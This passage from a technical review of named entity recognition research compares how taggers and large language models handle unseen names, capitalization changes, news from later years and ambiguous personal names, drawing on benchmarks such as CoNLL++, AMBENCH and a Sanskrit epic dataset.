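| GloVe | 98.4 | 96.3 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 87.2 |
| ELMo | 97.6 | 96.0 | 85.2 | 71.4 | 92.2 |
| BERT | 97.7 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 92.4 |

The figures are F1 scores on CoNLL-2003 for taggers with an LSTM and a CRF layer. Pretraining narrows the gap between names with a ratio of 1 and unseen names from 29 points to about 5. All four taggers do worse on names that the training data label only with other types than on unseen names. We would expect this from name regularity bias, and here it appears in ordinary news that nobody selected for difficulty.

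Some of these errors come from wrong labels in the data, not from the taggers. Fu and colleagues note that a name whose type differs between training and test data is more likely to be mislabeled. They used the ratio to look for wrong labels and corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences. The four taggers they retrained then scored about 0.8 points higher overall. The table uses the uncorrected data, and it doesn't show how often the context was enough to determine the type.

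The breakdown also helps explain why BERT scores 92.4 on unseen names here but only 82.2 on new names in the study by Taillé and colleagues. Their "new" group includes names that occur in the training data with another type, so some of the apparent drop in score on new names is due to misleading ones. Fu and colleagues' unseen group includes easier names that share a word with a training name.

A tagger can have a small gap between familiar and unfamiliar names because it is poor at both. One that received only the letters of each word scored 79.9 on names with a ratio of 1 and 77.6 on unseen names, and only 76.4 overall.

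Fu and colleagues also trained taggers on small samples of equal size from several collections and tested each tagger on the other collections. On web text from OntoNotes, a tagger trained on magazine articles scored 21.8 and one trained on CoNLL-2003 scored 17.5, although the CoNLL-2003 sample covered the test names better. By their measure of context, the phrases around names in the magazine articles were much closer to those in the web text. They conclude that unfamiliar contexts lower scores, as unfamiliar names do. But the magazine articles also had the advantage of following the same labelling rules as the web text, since both come from OntoNotes.

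### A large language model with labelled examples

Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Guided In-Context Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, break down results in a similar way for GPT-4o. They did not fine-tune the model. For each test sentence, a program added eight labelled training sentences to the prompt. The usual method, KATE, picks sentences that are similar overall to the test sentence. Their method, DEER, favours sentences that share words often found in or next to names, then prompts the model to reconsider words it may have labelled wrongly.

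| Dataset | Seen names | Unseen names made only of seen words | Unseen names with an unseen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 95.7 | 87.7 | 92.1 |
| OntoNotes (mixed) | 89.6 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| TweetNER7 (tweets) | 74.9 | 46.9 | 58.3 |
| NCBI (diseases) | 91.4 | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| BC2GM (genes) | 88.4 | 60.1 | 75.0 |

These are scores with DEER. Bai and colleagues don't name the metric for this breakdown, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores themselves.

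A large model that has learned many names still does worse on names missing from the training data, and the gap is widest in biomedical text and tweets. But on all five datasets, names made entirely of familiar words are harder than names that contain an unfamiliar word, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main problem.

One likely reason is that an unknown word stands out, while a name made of familiar words can be mistaken for ordinary text, as the Vietnamese name "My On" was. Familiar words may also make it harder to find where a name begins and ends. For example, a model trained on "breast cancer" as a disease may mark only those two words when the correct label is "inherited breast cancer". Exact matching counts this answer as wrong, even though the model recognised the disease.

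The examples in the prompt helped even when they couldn't have contained the name. On the disease dataset, DEER scored 3 points higher than KATE on seen names but 11 points higher on names with an unseen word. Better examples can show the model the labelling rules or similar contexts. On tweets, however, the two methods had the same score for names with an unseen word.

### Why unseen names may be harder for other reasons

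Seen and unseen names differ in more than whether they appeared in training, so a gap in scores between them may not be due to memorisation alone, though it is often taken as evidence of it. Names that occur repeatedly tend to be famous, and a rare name is more likely to contain words that seldom appeared in a network's pretraining text. Long names are less likely to recur in exactly the same form, and each additional word is another chance to get a boundary wrong. *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (2021) lists research on name length and on the consistency of a name's labels alongside research on overlap between training and test names, and treats all three as properties that may influence a tagger's score.

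Having seen a name in training may not help a tagger if the name is ambiguous. On the newsgroup posts in ACE2005, the taggers that Augenstein and colleagues tested scored close to zero on both seen and unseen names. The training data had mostly labelled those seen names as a different type.

The groups also contain different types of name. Going by the overlap figures of Taillé and colleagues, locations make up about 46% of the exact matches in the CoNLL-2003 test set but only 15% of the new names, while persons make up about 8% of the exact matches and 44% of the new names. This difference probably narrows the gap on CoNLL-2003, because taggers label persons relatively accurately there. It could widen the gap in a collection where most new names are products or films.

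Epure and Hennequin found that people also do worse on unfamiliar names, and the sentences around unseen names may offer less help. *Entity-Switched Datasets* swapped the names but kept the sentences the same, and BERT lost at most six points. In CoNLL-2003, BERT scores 13.5 points lower on new names than on exact matches. The two studies used and scored BERT differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the sentences account for part of the gap.

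### Reuters news from 2020

A tagger that had only memorised names from 1996 should perform poorly on news from a later decade. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, tested this with a new set of Reuters articles called CoNLL++. Almost all the articles in the CoNLL-2003 test set date from 5 to 7 December 1996, so Liu and Ritter randomly selected enough articles from 5 to 7 December 2020 to match its number of tokens.

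The two researchers labelled the new articles themselves, following the style of the original labels. To check their consistency, they mixed in articles from the original test set, and their labels agreed with the existing ones at an F1 of 95.5. They then trained more than 20 models on the 1996 training data and tested most of them five times on both the original and new test sets. No model was pretrained on data from the period of the new test articles.

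| Tagger | 1996 test set | 2020 test set | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF with GloVe | 91.0 | 72.6 | −18.4 |
| Stanford NER | 88.3 | 76.6 | −11.7 |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF with GloVe | 90.3 | 84.4 | −5.9 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 92.4 | 87.1 | −5.3 |
| BERT-base | 91.4 | 87.7 | −3.7 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 89.9 | −1.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 92.6 | 93.2 | +0.6 |
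| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.0 |

The older taggers lost a lot of accuracy on new text, while the best pretrained ones lost none. Larger models also did better. The smallest version of T5, a model that writes its answers as text, lost 2.6 points, and the largest gained 0.6.

Liu and Ritter found that, across the models, each additional point on the 1996 test went with about 2.7 additional points on the 2020 test. The gains on the new test should have been smaller than those on the old one if developers had fitted their models to the peculiarities of the old test set, which they had used for almost twenty years.

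Liu and Ritter also shuffled the CoNLL-2003 articles into new training, development and test portions and retrained the models. Overfitted models should have done worse on the new test portion, but 15 of 17 did better. This check is less convincing than the comparison with 2020. The original training and test articles are months apart, but shuffling puts articles from the same days in both the training and test portions, which probably gives them more names in common and makes the test easier. They acknowledge that their one new split may have been easy.

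They instead blame drift, by which they mean the time gap between a model's pretraining text and the text it has to label. When they pretrained ELMo again on news from 2016 to 2019, its score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8 and its score on the old test hardly changed. The same treatment raised Flair's score on the 2020 articles by only 1.2 points and lowered its score on the old test by 1.6.

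The evidence is weaker for RoBERTa. Liu and Ritter gave copies of RoBERTa-base extra pretraining on news from a single year each. The 2007 copy scored 92.9 on the 2020 articles and the 2019 copy scored 93.3, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. However, RoBERTa had already learned from recent text, so a small amount of extra pretraining on old news was unlikely to make it out of date.

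The BiLSTM-CRF and the BiLSTM-CNN-CRF both used GloVe vectors trained on text up to 2014, yet their scores on the 2020 articles differ by 12 points, so drift can't explain all the results in the table. A tagger's design or implementation evidently matters too.

The study also does not separate the effect of new names from that of new topics or new ways of writing, which Liu and Ritter leave to future research. They did rule out one difference in format. Lists of sports results and similar tables make up 71 of the 231 articles in the old test set and contain more than half of its persons and organisations. The new set has fewer such articles, but removing them did not affect the results.

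The results are encouraging for anyone who uses a recent tagger on news, but they don't show that RoBERTa relies on context. Its pretraining text included news up to 2019, so it already contained many of the names that were new since 1996. The ordinary turnover of names in 24 years of Reuters news is also a much easier test than the names chosen for RockNER.

### Text without capitals

A capital letter in the middle of an English sentence usually marks a name. A tagger can easily learn this if its input includes the letters of each word, because "York" and "york" then produce different vectors. In edited news, almost every name is capitalized and most ordinary words aren't, so relying on capitals quickly reduces the tagger's errors in training. The tagger then tends to miss names in lower-case text.

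Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, lowercased the CoNLL-2003 test set. The F1 of a BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo vectors fell from 92.5 to 34.5, although the names and their contexts were otherwise unchanged and people can read such text with little trouble.

Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, tested three taggers on lower-case and all-capitals text.

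| Tagger | Test data | Ordinary | Lower case | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF with hand-designed features | CoNLL-2003 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 75.2 |
| BiLSTM-CRF | CoNLL-2003 | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | CoNLL-2003 | 92.0 | 34.8 | 71.6 |
| CRF with hand-designed features | OntoNotes | 81.7 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| BiLSTM-CRF | OntoNotes | 87.6 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | OntoNotes | 88.7 | 66.6 | 48.9 |

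The BiLSTM-CRF found almost no entities in the lower-case version of CoNLL-2003. All three taggers did better on upper-case text after training on CoNLL-2003 and better on lower-case text after training on OntoNotes. CoNLL-2003 has many headlines and sports tables in capitals, so its taggers were trained on some upper-case text. OntoNotes presumably includes more text with few capitals.

The problem also occurs in other languages. On lower-case text, the BiLSTM-CRF scored 1.0 in Spanish, 2.0 in Dutch and 6.5 in German. The German result is striking because German capitalises every noun, so a capital letter is a much weaker sign of a name.

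Writing a name in all capitals can also stop a tagger from recognising it, even if the name appeared in the training data. "Ohio" occurs fifteen times in the CoNLL-2003 training data, but the BiLSTM-CRF missed it in the tweet "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT".

This also happens in real collections. When Augenstein and colleagues trained three taggers on OntoNotes newswire, two of them scored zero on broadcast news from ACE2005, where the names were all in lower case. Changing capitals still altered the answers of most kinds of newer model in the FLUKE tests of 2025, though it hardly changed BERT's.

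### Remedies and what they cost

Mayhew and colleagues compared several remedies, all of which change only the capitalization of the training or test text. Some use a *truecaser*, a program that predicts where the capitals should be. Their truecaser is an LSTM that processes text letter by letter and was trained on Wikipedia.

| Training text | Test text | Ordinary CoNLL-2003 | Lower-case CoNLL-2003 | Twitter |
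|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 92.5 | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Lower case | Lower case | 89.3 | 89.3 | 53.1 |
| Ordinary plus a lower-case copy | Unchanged | 91.7 | 89.3 | 66.1 |
| Half of the sentences in lower case | Unchanged | 91.7 | 89.1 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary | Truecased | 82.9 | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| Truecased | Truecased | 90.3 | 90.3 | 62.7 |

The figures are F1 scores for the tagger with ELMo vectors. The Twitter scores do not account for the type of each name, and none of the training text came from Twitter.

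Adding a lower-case copy of the training data lowered scores on ordinary text by less than a point and raised them on lower-case text by 55 points. Changing half of the original sentences to lower case worked nearly as well, so the gain didn't come from having more sentences. Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, repeated the experiments and again got the best results from changing half of the data, though with slightly lower scores.

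Restoring capitals only in the test text worked poorly. The truecaser's F1 was 93 on Wikipedia but only 77 on CoNLL-2003, partly because Reuters headlines, bylines and league tables use capitals in ways it couldn't predict. A tagger trained on the original text had learned those patterns. When Mayhew and colleagues also ran the truecaser on the training text, the capitalization of the training and test text matched, and most of the loss in accuracy disappeared.

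Training and testing entirely in lower case lowered the score on CoNLL-2003 by only three points, whereas a tagger trained on normally capitalized text lost 58 points when tested without capitals. Names and contexts therefore contain nearly enough information for the task without capitals, and most of the 58-point loss was avoidable. Much of BERT's reliance on names was also avoidable in the retraining experiments of Ghaddar and colleagues.

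Bodapati and colleagues added all-capitals and lower-case copies of the training data. The BiLSTM-CRF then scored 85.3 on lower-case CoNLL-2003 and 83.8 on the all-capitals version, and lost only 0.4 points on ordinary text. The loss on ordinary text was larger in Dutch, at 2.5 points, and German, at 2.7. Discarding capitals altogether lowered scores by 5 points in English and by 8 to 10 in the other three languages tested.

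Their tests on Twitter show why a tagger shouldn't ignore capitals. Adding the altered copies raised the scores of all three taggers by 3 to 4 points. But a tagger without access to capitals missed the water park in "Someone come with me to Raging Waters on Monday", where the capitals are the best sign that two ordinary words form a name.

A truecaser can also supply evidence without changing the text. In *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, Mayhew, Gupta and Roth (2019) gave a BiLSTM-CRF tagger the truecaser's predictions as an additional input. The tagger did better on lower-case text, even when it already used a version of BERT that ignores capitals, and achieved the best score on WNUT 2017 at the time.

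### How the losses compare

The size of the loss depends on both the change and the tagger.

| Tagger | New names compared with exact matches | News from 2020 compared with 1996 | Lower case compared with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF without ELMo or BERT | −12 | −18 | −90 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | −10 | −5 | −57 to −58 |
| BERT-large | −14 | −2 | none, if the version ignores capitals |
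| RoBERTa-large | not tested | +1 | not tested |

The figures are differences in F1 points for taggers trained on CoNLL-2003, rounded from studies by Taillé and colleagues, Liu and Ritter, Bodapati and colleagues, and Mayhew and colleagues. The first column compares two groups of names within one test set, so it overstates the effect on the whole score. The BERT results in that column use fixed weights, while those for the 2020 news use a fine-tuned model.

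The rankings differ from column to column, so a tagger's result under one condition is a poor guide to its result under another. The ELMo tagger has the smallest gap on new names but loses more than half of its score without capitals, while BERT has the largest gap on new names but does well on later news. On edited news with normal capitals, a recent pretrained tagger loses little accuracy. Tweets are much harder, but unfamiliar names seem to explain only part of the difficulty.

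## Whether large language models still rely on names

Large language models are trained on far more text than earlier taggers, so their training covers more names and more contexts. Three studies from 2026 examine whether this has ended the reliance on names. They tested different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhan, Wang and Huang conclude that these models do not depend on memorised names. Pham and colleagues report that the models overlook thousands of real people's names, and Sarkar and colleagues report that fine-tuned models miss most names absent from their training data. None of the studies measured how often a model bases its label on the name even when the context settles the entity's type.

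### Replacing the labels with letters

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang fine-tuned eight open models from the Llama, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. With the bracket format, the models averaged an F1 of 93.6 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 91.7 for an ordinary BERT tagger. Two further experiments were meant to show whether such models recognise names or have only memorised each name's label.

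In one experiment, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and put five labelled examples in the prompt. They argue that a model that had memorised names and their labels in pretraining should do well without fine-tuning. All eight models scored far below their fine-tuned versions.

In the other test, Zhan and colleagues replaced the label words with arbitrary letters, such as A for organisation and B for person. In "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", Havel and Albright became B, and Czech became D. F1 changed by −0.17 points on average when the instructions explained the letters and by +0.01 when the models had to learn them from the training examples. On CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02. Users have to rebuild CleanCoNLL with scripts, so its finished form is unlikely to be in any pretraining data. Zhan and colleagues conclude that large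 language models "do not rely on entity-label memorization".

The experiment with letters can't show whether a model relies on names, because the names and their contexts stayed the same. A program that only memorises names and their labels would pass it. The name-list baseline from the CoNLL-2003 competition, for example, would store "Havel" with B instead of PER and still score 59.6. A language model that already classifies Havel as a person only has to learn that B means person.

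The experiment does help with a narrower worry, that models repeat labelled data they were trained on. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT reproducing the opening lines of the CoNLL-2003 training data, including the labels, and reports the same of two other models. People had uploaded the dataset to GitHub several times. A model that tagged by reproducing such lines would presumably do worse when letters replaced the labels, but the eight models in the experiment did not do worse.

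The low scores with five examples are also weak evidence. Five sentences can't convey all the labelling rules of CoNLL-2003, such as when a city's name stands for a team. Model size may also matter, since the same article lists scores of 90.0 to 90.9 on this dataset for GPT-3, a much larger model that other researchers had prompted without fine-tuning.

One published error looks more like a case of relying on the name. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B labelled "Permian" a location. The annotators chose "miscellaneous", the label for adjectives formed from names, and a BERT-based tagger gave the same label. Zhan and colleagues attribute the error to what Llama learned in pretraining, where the word is usually associated with a region. But the Permian Basin is a region, and a careful reader who didn't know the annotators' rules could easily have labelled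 it a location too.

Wrong types make up 38.2% of Llama's errors and 29.0% of the BERT-based tagger's. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that prior knowledge often conflicts with the annotation rules. However, these shares exaggerate the difference between the models. Their F1 scores imply that each gave a wrong type to roughly 160 of the 5,648 names. Llama's share is higher mainly because it missed far fewer names and so made fewer errors in total.

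Only Llama found the name "Marcello Cuttitta", which Zhan and colleagues credit to its extensive knowledge of the world. That Marcello Cuttitta is a person, or that Marcello is a first name, is information about the name rather than the context. So part of their explanation for the model's success is that it has learned more about names.

### Real people whose names resemble other things

Pham and colleagues built AMBENCH, a test of whether language models recognise unusual personal names. They searched genealogy websites and other collections for real names one letter away from the name of a place, company, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Examples include "Adomite", a surname close to the mineral adamite, as well as "Canad", "Versache" and "Mercedees". They discarded any name that also belonged to something non-human in Wikidata, which left about 12,000.

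GPT-4o then wrote two-sentence templates meant to suit both a person and a thing, and two people checked them. The final test has 25 templates, five for each kind of resemblance, and about 60,000 combinations of name and template. For comparison, the researchers also used 200 of the most popular American first names. They asked twelve language models to list the personal information in each text and categorize each item.

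| | Place | Company | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | Overall | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Flair (older tagger) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
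| People | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

The figures are recall for persons, and the first five columns group the names by what they resemble. The models' overall figures give more weight to groups with more names, while the overall figure for humans is a plain average of the groups. Plain averages for the models would be 0.82 for GPT-5-mini, 0.62 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Flair.

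GPT-5 found 97% of the common names but only 72% of the unusual ones. The templates were the same for both, so the names must have caused the drop. This is good evidence that recent language models still get much of their accuracy from names.

AMBENCH is poor evidence that large language models neglect context, because Pham and colleagues chose templates that don't settle the entity's type. In one mineral template, the writer is "currently searching for" X, and some say that "the subject holds secrets". If X is "Adomite", a mineral is a sensible guess. In "I recently got feedback from Mercedees on my proposal", "Mercedees" is more likely to be a misspelt company name than a person's rare name. Even an ideal reader would have to go by the name in these cases and would often be wrong, so most errors in AMBENCH are not failures to use decisive context.

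Pham and colleagues call these errors name regularity bias, but in AMBENCH, unlike NRB, the context rarely shows that the name is misleading.

The templates for place-like names are a partial exception. Their second sentence refers to X as "she" or "her", which suggests that X is a person, although writers sometimes call a country "she" too. GPT-5 found 87% of these names but only 12% of the mineral-like ones, which would fit a model that uses contextual clues when it has them. But the groups contain different names as well as different templates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pronoun's effect. GPT-5 also did well on syndrome-like names, whose templates have no such pronoun, perhaps because a name like "Erlers Danlos" looks like two surnames.

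Another result suggests that context affected the answers. Most models labelled at least 10% of the unusual names inconsistently, labelling a name as a person's in some templates but not in others. A model that used only the name would have given the same answer every time. Pham and colleagues count this inconsistency as a fault, which it is when the goal is to protect privacy.

GPT-4o left 84% of the mineral-like names out of its answers. Pham and colleagues consider this worse than giving a name the wrong type, since a program that removes personal data would then leave the name in the text. The omissions are harder to interpret as a measure of NER, because the prompt asked only for personal information. A model that classified Adomite as a mineral would be following the prompt by leaving it out. Flair, which labels every name it finds, left out only 3% of these names, but put more than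 half of them in a category other than person, place or organisation. The comparison between GPT-5 and Flair is therefore partly between two tasks, finding personal information and labelling all names.

### What people and hints add to the AMBENCH results

Pham and colleagues gave some of the same templates to 204 volunteers, about 40 for each kind of resemblance. The volunteers had trouble with the same groups of names as GPT-5. Mineral-like names were the hardest, followed by company-like names. The volunteers scored 66% on unusual names, but this cannot be compared directly with the models' scores because the researchers showed them names that the models often got wrong. The result does show that people naturally make many of these errors too.

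The survey also included well-known places, companies and other things that are not people, and the volunteers labelled 40% of them as persons. For places the share was 71%, probably because of the word "she". So the place templates favour the answer "person", which partly explains a high recall on them.

The tests of language models had no such control. Every AMBENCH text contains a personal name, so a model that labelled every name as a person would have perfect recall and no false positives. The test in which every person was called "Dodo" had the same weakness. Putting real minerals and companies in the same templates would show whether a model with high recall can distinguish them from people.

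Pham and colleagues tested the effect of hints in the prompt. They first told three models to consider carefully whether an unusual phrase might be a name, then added a worked example in which "Italys" was a person.

| | Original prompt | With the instruction | With the instruction and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

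The figures are overall recall on the unusual names. The example had its largest effect on mineral-like names, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 0.33 to 0.83. The example probably made the model more likely to label any odd name as a person's, since it could not have taught the model 589 rare surnames. In terms of Bayes' rule, it changed the prior odds but not the evidence from the name and the context. That helps when every name in the test is a person's, but it could cause errors in a text about minerals.

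In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reached a recall of 0.92 to 0.93 overall and almost 1 on common names. They think that the best current models may have closed the gap and that the benchmark needs to be harder. The scores could have risen without better use of context, because these models may recognize a larger number of rare surnames or be more likely to label an unfamiliar name as a person's.

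### Seen and unseen names in a Sanskrit epic

Sarkar and colleagues built the *Padārtha* benchmark from the *Mahābhārata* and used it to compare fine-tuned and prompted language models on names that appear in its training data and names that don't. About half of the test mentions are unseen because the researchers selected verses with rare names. The script has no capital letters, so a model can't use them to find names.

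| Model | Method | Seen names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | Trained on the epic | 71.9 | 8.8 |
| MuRIL | Fine-tuned | 80.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Five examples | 30.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Five examples | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Five examples | 86.3 | 67.2 |

The figures are recall in percent, with five broad entity types such as person and location. MuRIL is an encoder like BERT, pretrained on Indian languages. In the rows with five examples, a program chose the training verses most similar to the test verse and added them to the prompt.

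The two Gemma rows are the most informative because they show the same model with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 18 points on seen names but by less than 1 point on unseen ones. For Qwen, the gains were 51 and 7 points. Training on tens of thousands of labelled mentions therefore helped these models mostly with names they had already seen.

This probably understates how much the models improved with fine-tuning, though. The five-example prompt included an instruction to mark a word when in doubt, while fine-tuning made the models more cautious, so they marked fewer doubtful words. Gemma's precision rose from 48% to 79%. Unseen names are the most likely to look doubtful, so the improvement may not show up as higher recall.

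The same instruction explains part of Gemini's lead. Gemini had a recall of 77% over all names and a precision of 66%, whereas fine-tuned Gemma had a recall of 52% and a precision of 79%. But Gemini's F1 was also higher (71.1 against 62.6), so it was not just marking more words.

Gemini gave the right type to 59.5% of the mentions where a name doesn't have its usual type, and a wrong type to 27.1%. Fine-tuned Gemma gave a wrong type to about as many, 27.4%, but got only 25.3% right and missed the rest. Among the mentions each model found, Gemini was right 69% of the time and Gemma 48%. The published figures combine all wrong types, so they don't show how often a model wrongly chose the name's most frequent type.

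Relying on the name works especially poorly in this dataset. With 18 narrow types, the context provided 1.19 bits of V-information per mention and the name provided −0.31, meaning that the name was misleading on average. In the English datasets that Ma and colleagues examined, names carried more information than contexts. Much of the difference is probably because this dataset uses verses chosen for their rare names.

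The result shows that a network could have learned more about types from context than from the name, but it doesn't explain most of the models' mistakes. V-information measures only how well a model can tell the type once it knows where the name is, and about three quarters of fine-tuned Gemma's errors on the broad types were names it didn't mark at all. When Sarkar and colleagues gave Gemma the correct boundaries, along with five examples, its F1 on the broad types rose from 45.3 to 66.1. Finding the names was a large part of the difficulty, as it was for BERT with Vietnamese names.

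### What "unseen" means after pretraining

A name absent from the labelled training sentences is unseen for a tagger trained only on those sentences, but a language model may have encountered it in pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's pretraining data may have included the *Mahābhārata*, which is freely available. The same is true of the other language models. Gemini's data could also have included translations and reference works, such as the public 1904 index of names that supplied the descriptions for the labels. The labels themselves are new, but Gemini could have learned from these texts that Arjuna is a man. Its recall of 67.2% on "unseen" names may therefore come from information about the characters learned in pretraining, from the context in the verses, or from both.

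Sarkar and colleagues also count a name as unseen unless exactly the same form occurs in the training data. Sanskrit names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so "Śaunakasya" ("of Śaunaka") would count as unseen even if the model had been trained on other forms of Śaunaka. Similarly, an epithet such as "Kuntīputra" ("son of Kuntī") may be new as a word even if both of its parts are familiar. Some of the unseen names are therefore not entirely new, which makes the low recall of the fine-tuned models more striking.

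English tests have the same problem, as with RoBERTa and the Reuters articles from 2020. Even a rare name may have been seen before. Pham and colleagues counted the search results for each AMBENCH name and found that the models generally recognized company-like and bacterium-like names better when the names were more common. For mineral-like names, recall rose with frequency only up to a point and then tended to fall. Familiarity evidently helps, but it doesn't fully determine how a model reads a name that looks like something else.

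One remedy is to search the pretraining text itself. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact strings in web-scale collections. A search of one such collection found that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, were contaminated. Researchers could count how often each test name occurs with the same kind of search, then plot accuracy against that count instead of dividing names into seen and unseen. But the makers of most leading models don't publish their pretraining text, and an exact search would also miss other spellings and inflected forms.

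Invented names avoid the problem but make the text less realistic. *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning rather than NER, replaces the real entities in documents with fictitious ones and has models answer questions about the documents. Every model did worse on the fictitious documents when the *correct answer* changed with the entities. For questions whose answers stayed the same, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Some recent models therefore handle unfamiliar names well when the answer doesn't depend on them. These results don't apply directly to NER, where the answer is always about the name.

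### Models and situations that remain untested

The FLUKE study by Otmakhova and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, apparently the most recent models in a substitution test for NER. In its name-origin test, average instability was 25.0 for the five large language models and 27.2 for the three smaller fine-tuned models, but the test had too few sentences for this difference to show a clear improvement. The answers of large language models still depend on which names are in the sentence, although unfamiliar names didn't generally make them worse.

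No published substitution test for NER seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. The newest results come from other kinds of test.

| Study | Large language models covered | What the test varies | Does the context settle the type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters | Label words | Not measured |
| Pham and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-5, and later Gemini 3.0 | Common or unusual names in the same templates | Usually not |
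| Sarkar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemini 3 Flash | Seen or unseen names in different verses | Not measured for each mention |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | Names and some common nouns | Not measured |

None of these studies isolates contexts that determine the entity's type, which would be needed to test the narrower criticism of taggers. Pham and colleagues note that earlier work had shown name regularity bias in models like BERT but not in large language models, and their own templates are too ambiguous to show whether large language models have it.

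Current models could first be tested on NRB, but its sentences come from Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in their training data. A cleaner test would put the AMBENCH names into sentences that allow only a person, such as "My name is Adomite". It should also include real minerals in sentences that allow only a mineral, so that a model could not pass by labeling everything a person. If a model that fails on the ambiguous templates gets these sentences right, it relies on names only when the context leaves the type unclear. If it still labels Adomite a mineral, it has the fault that Ghaddar and colleagues found in BERT.
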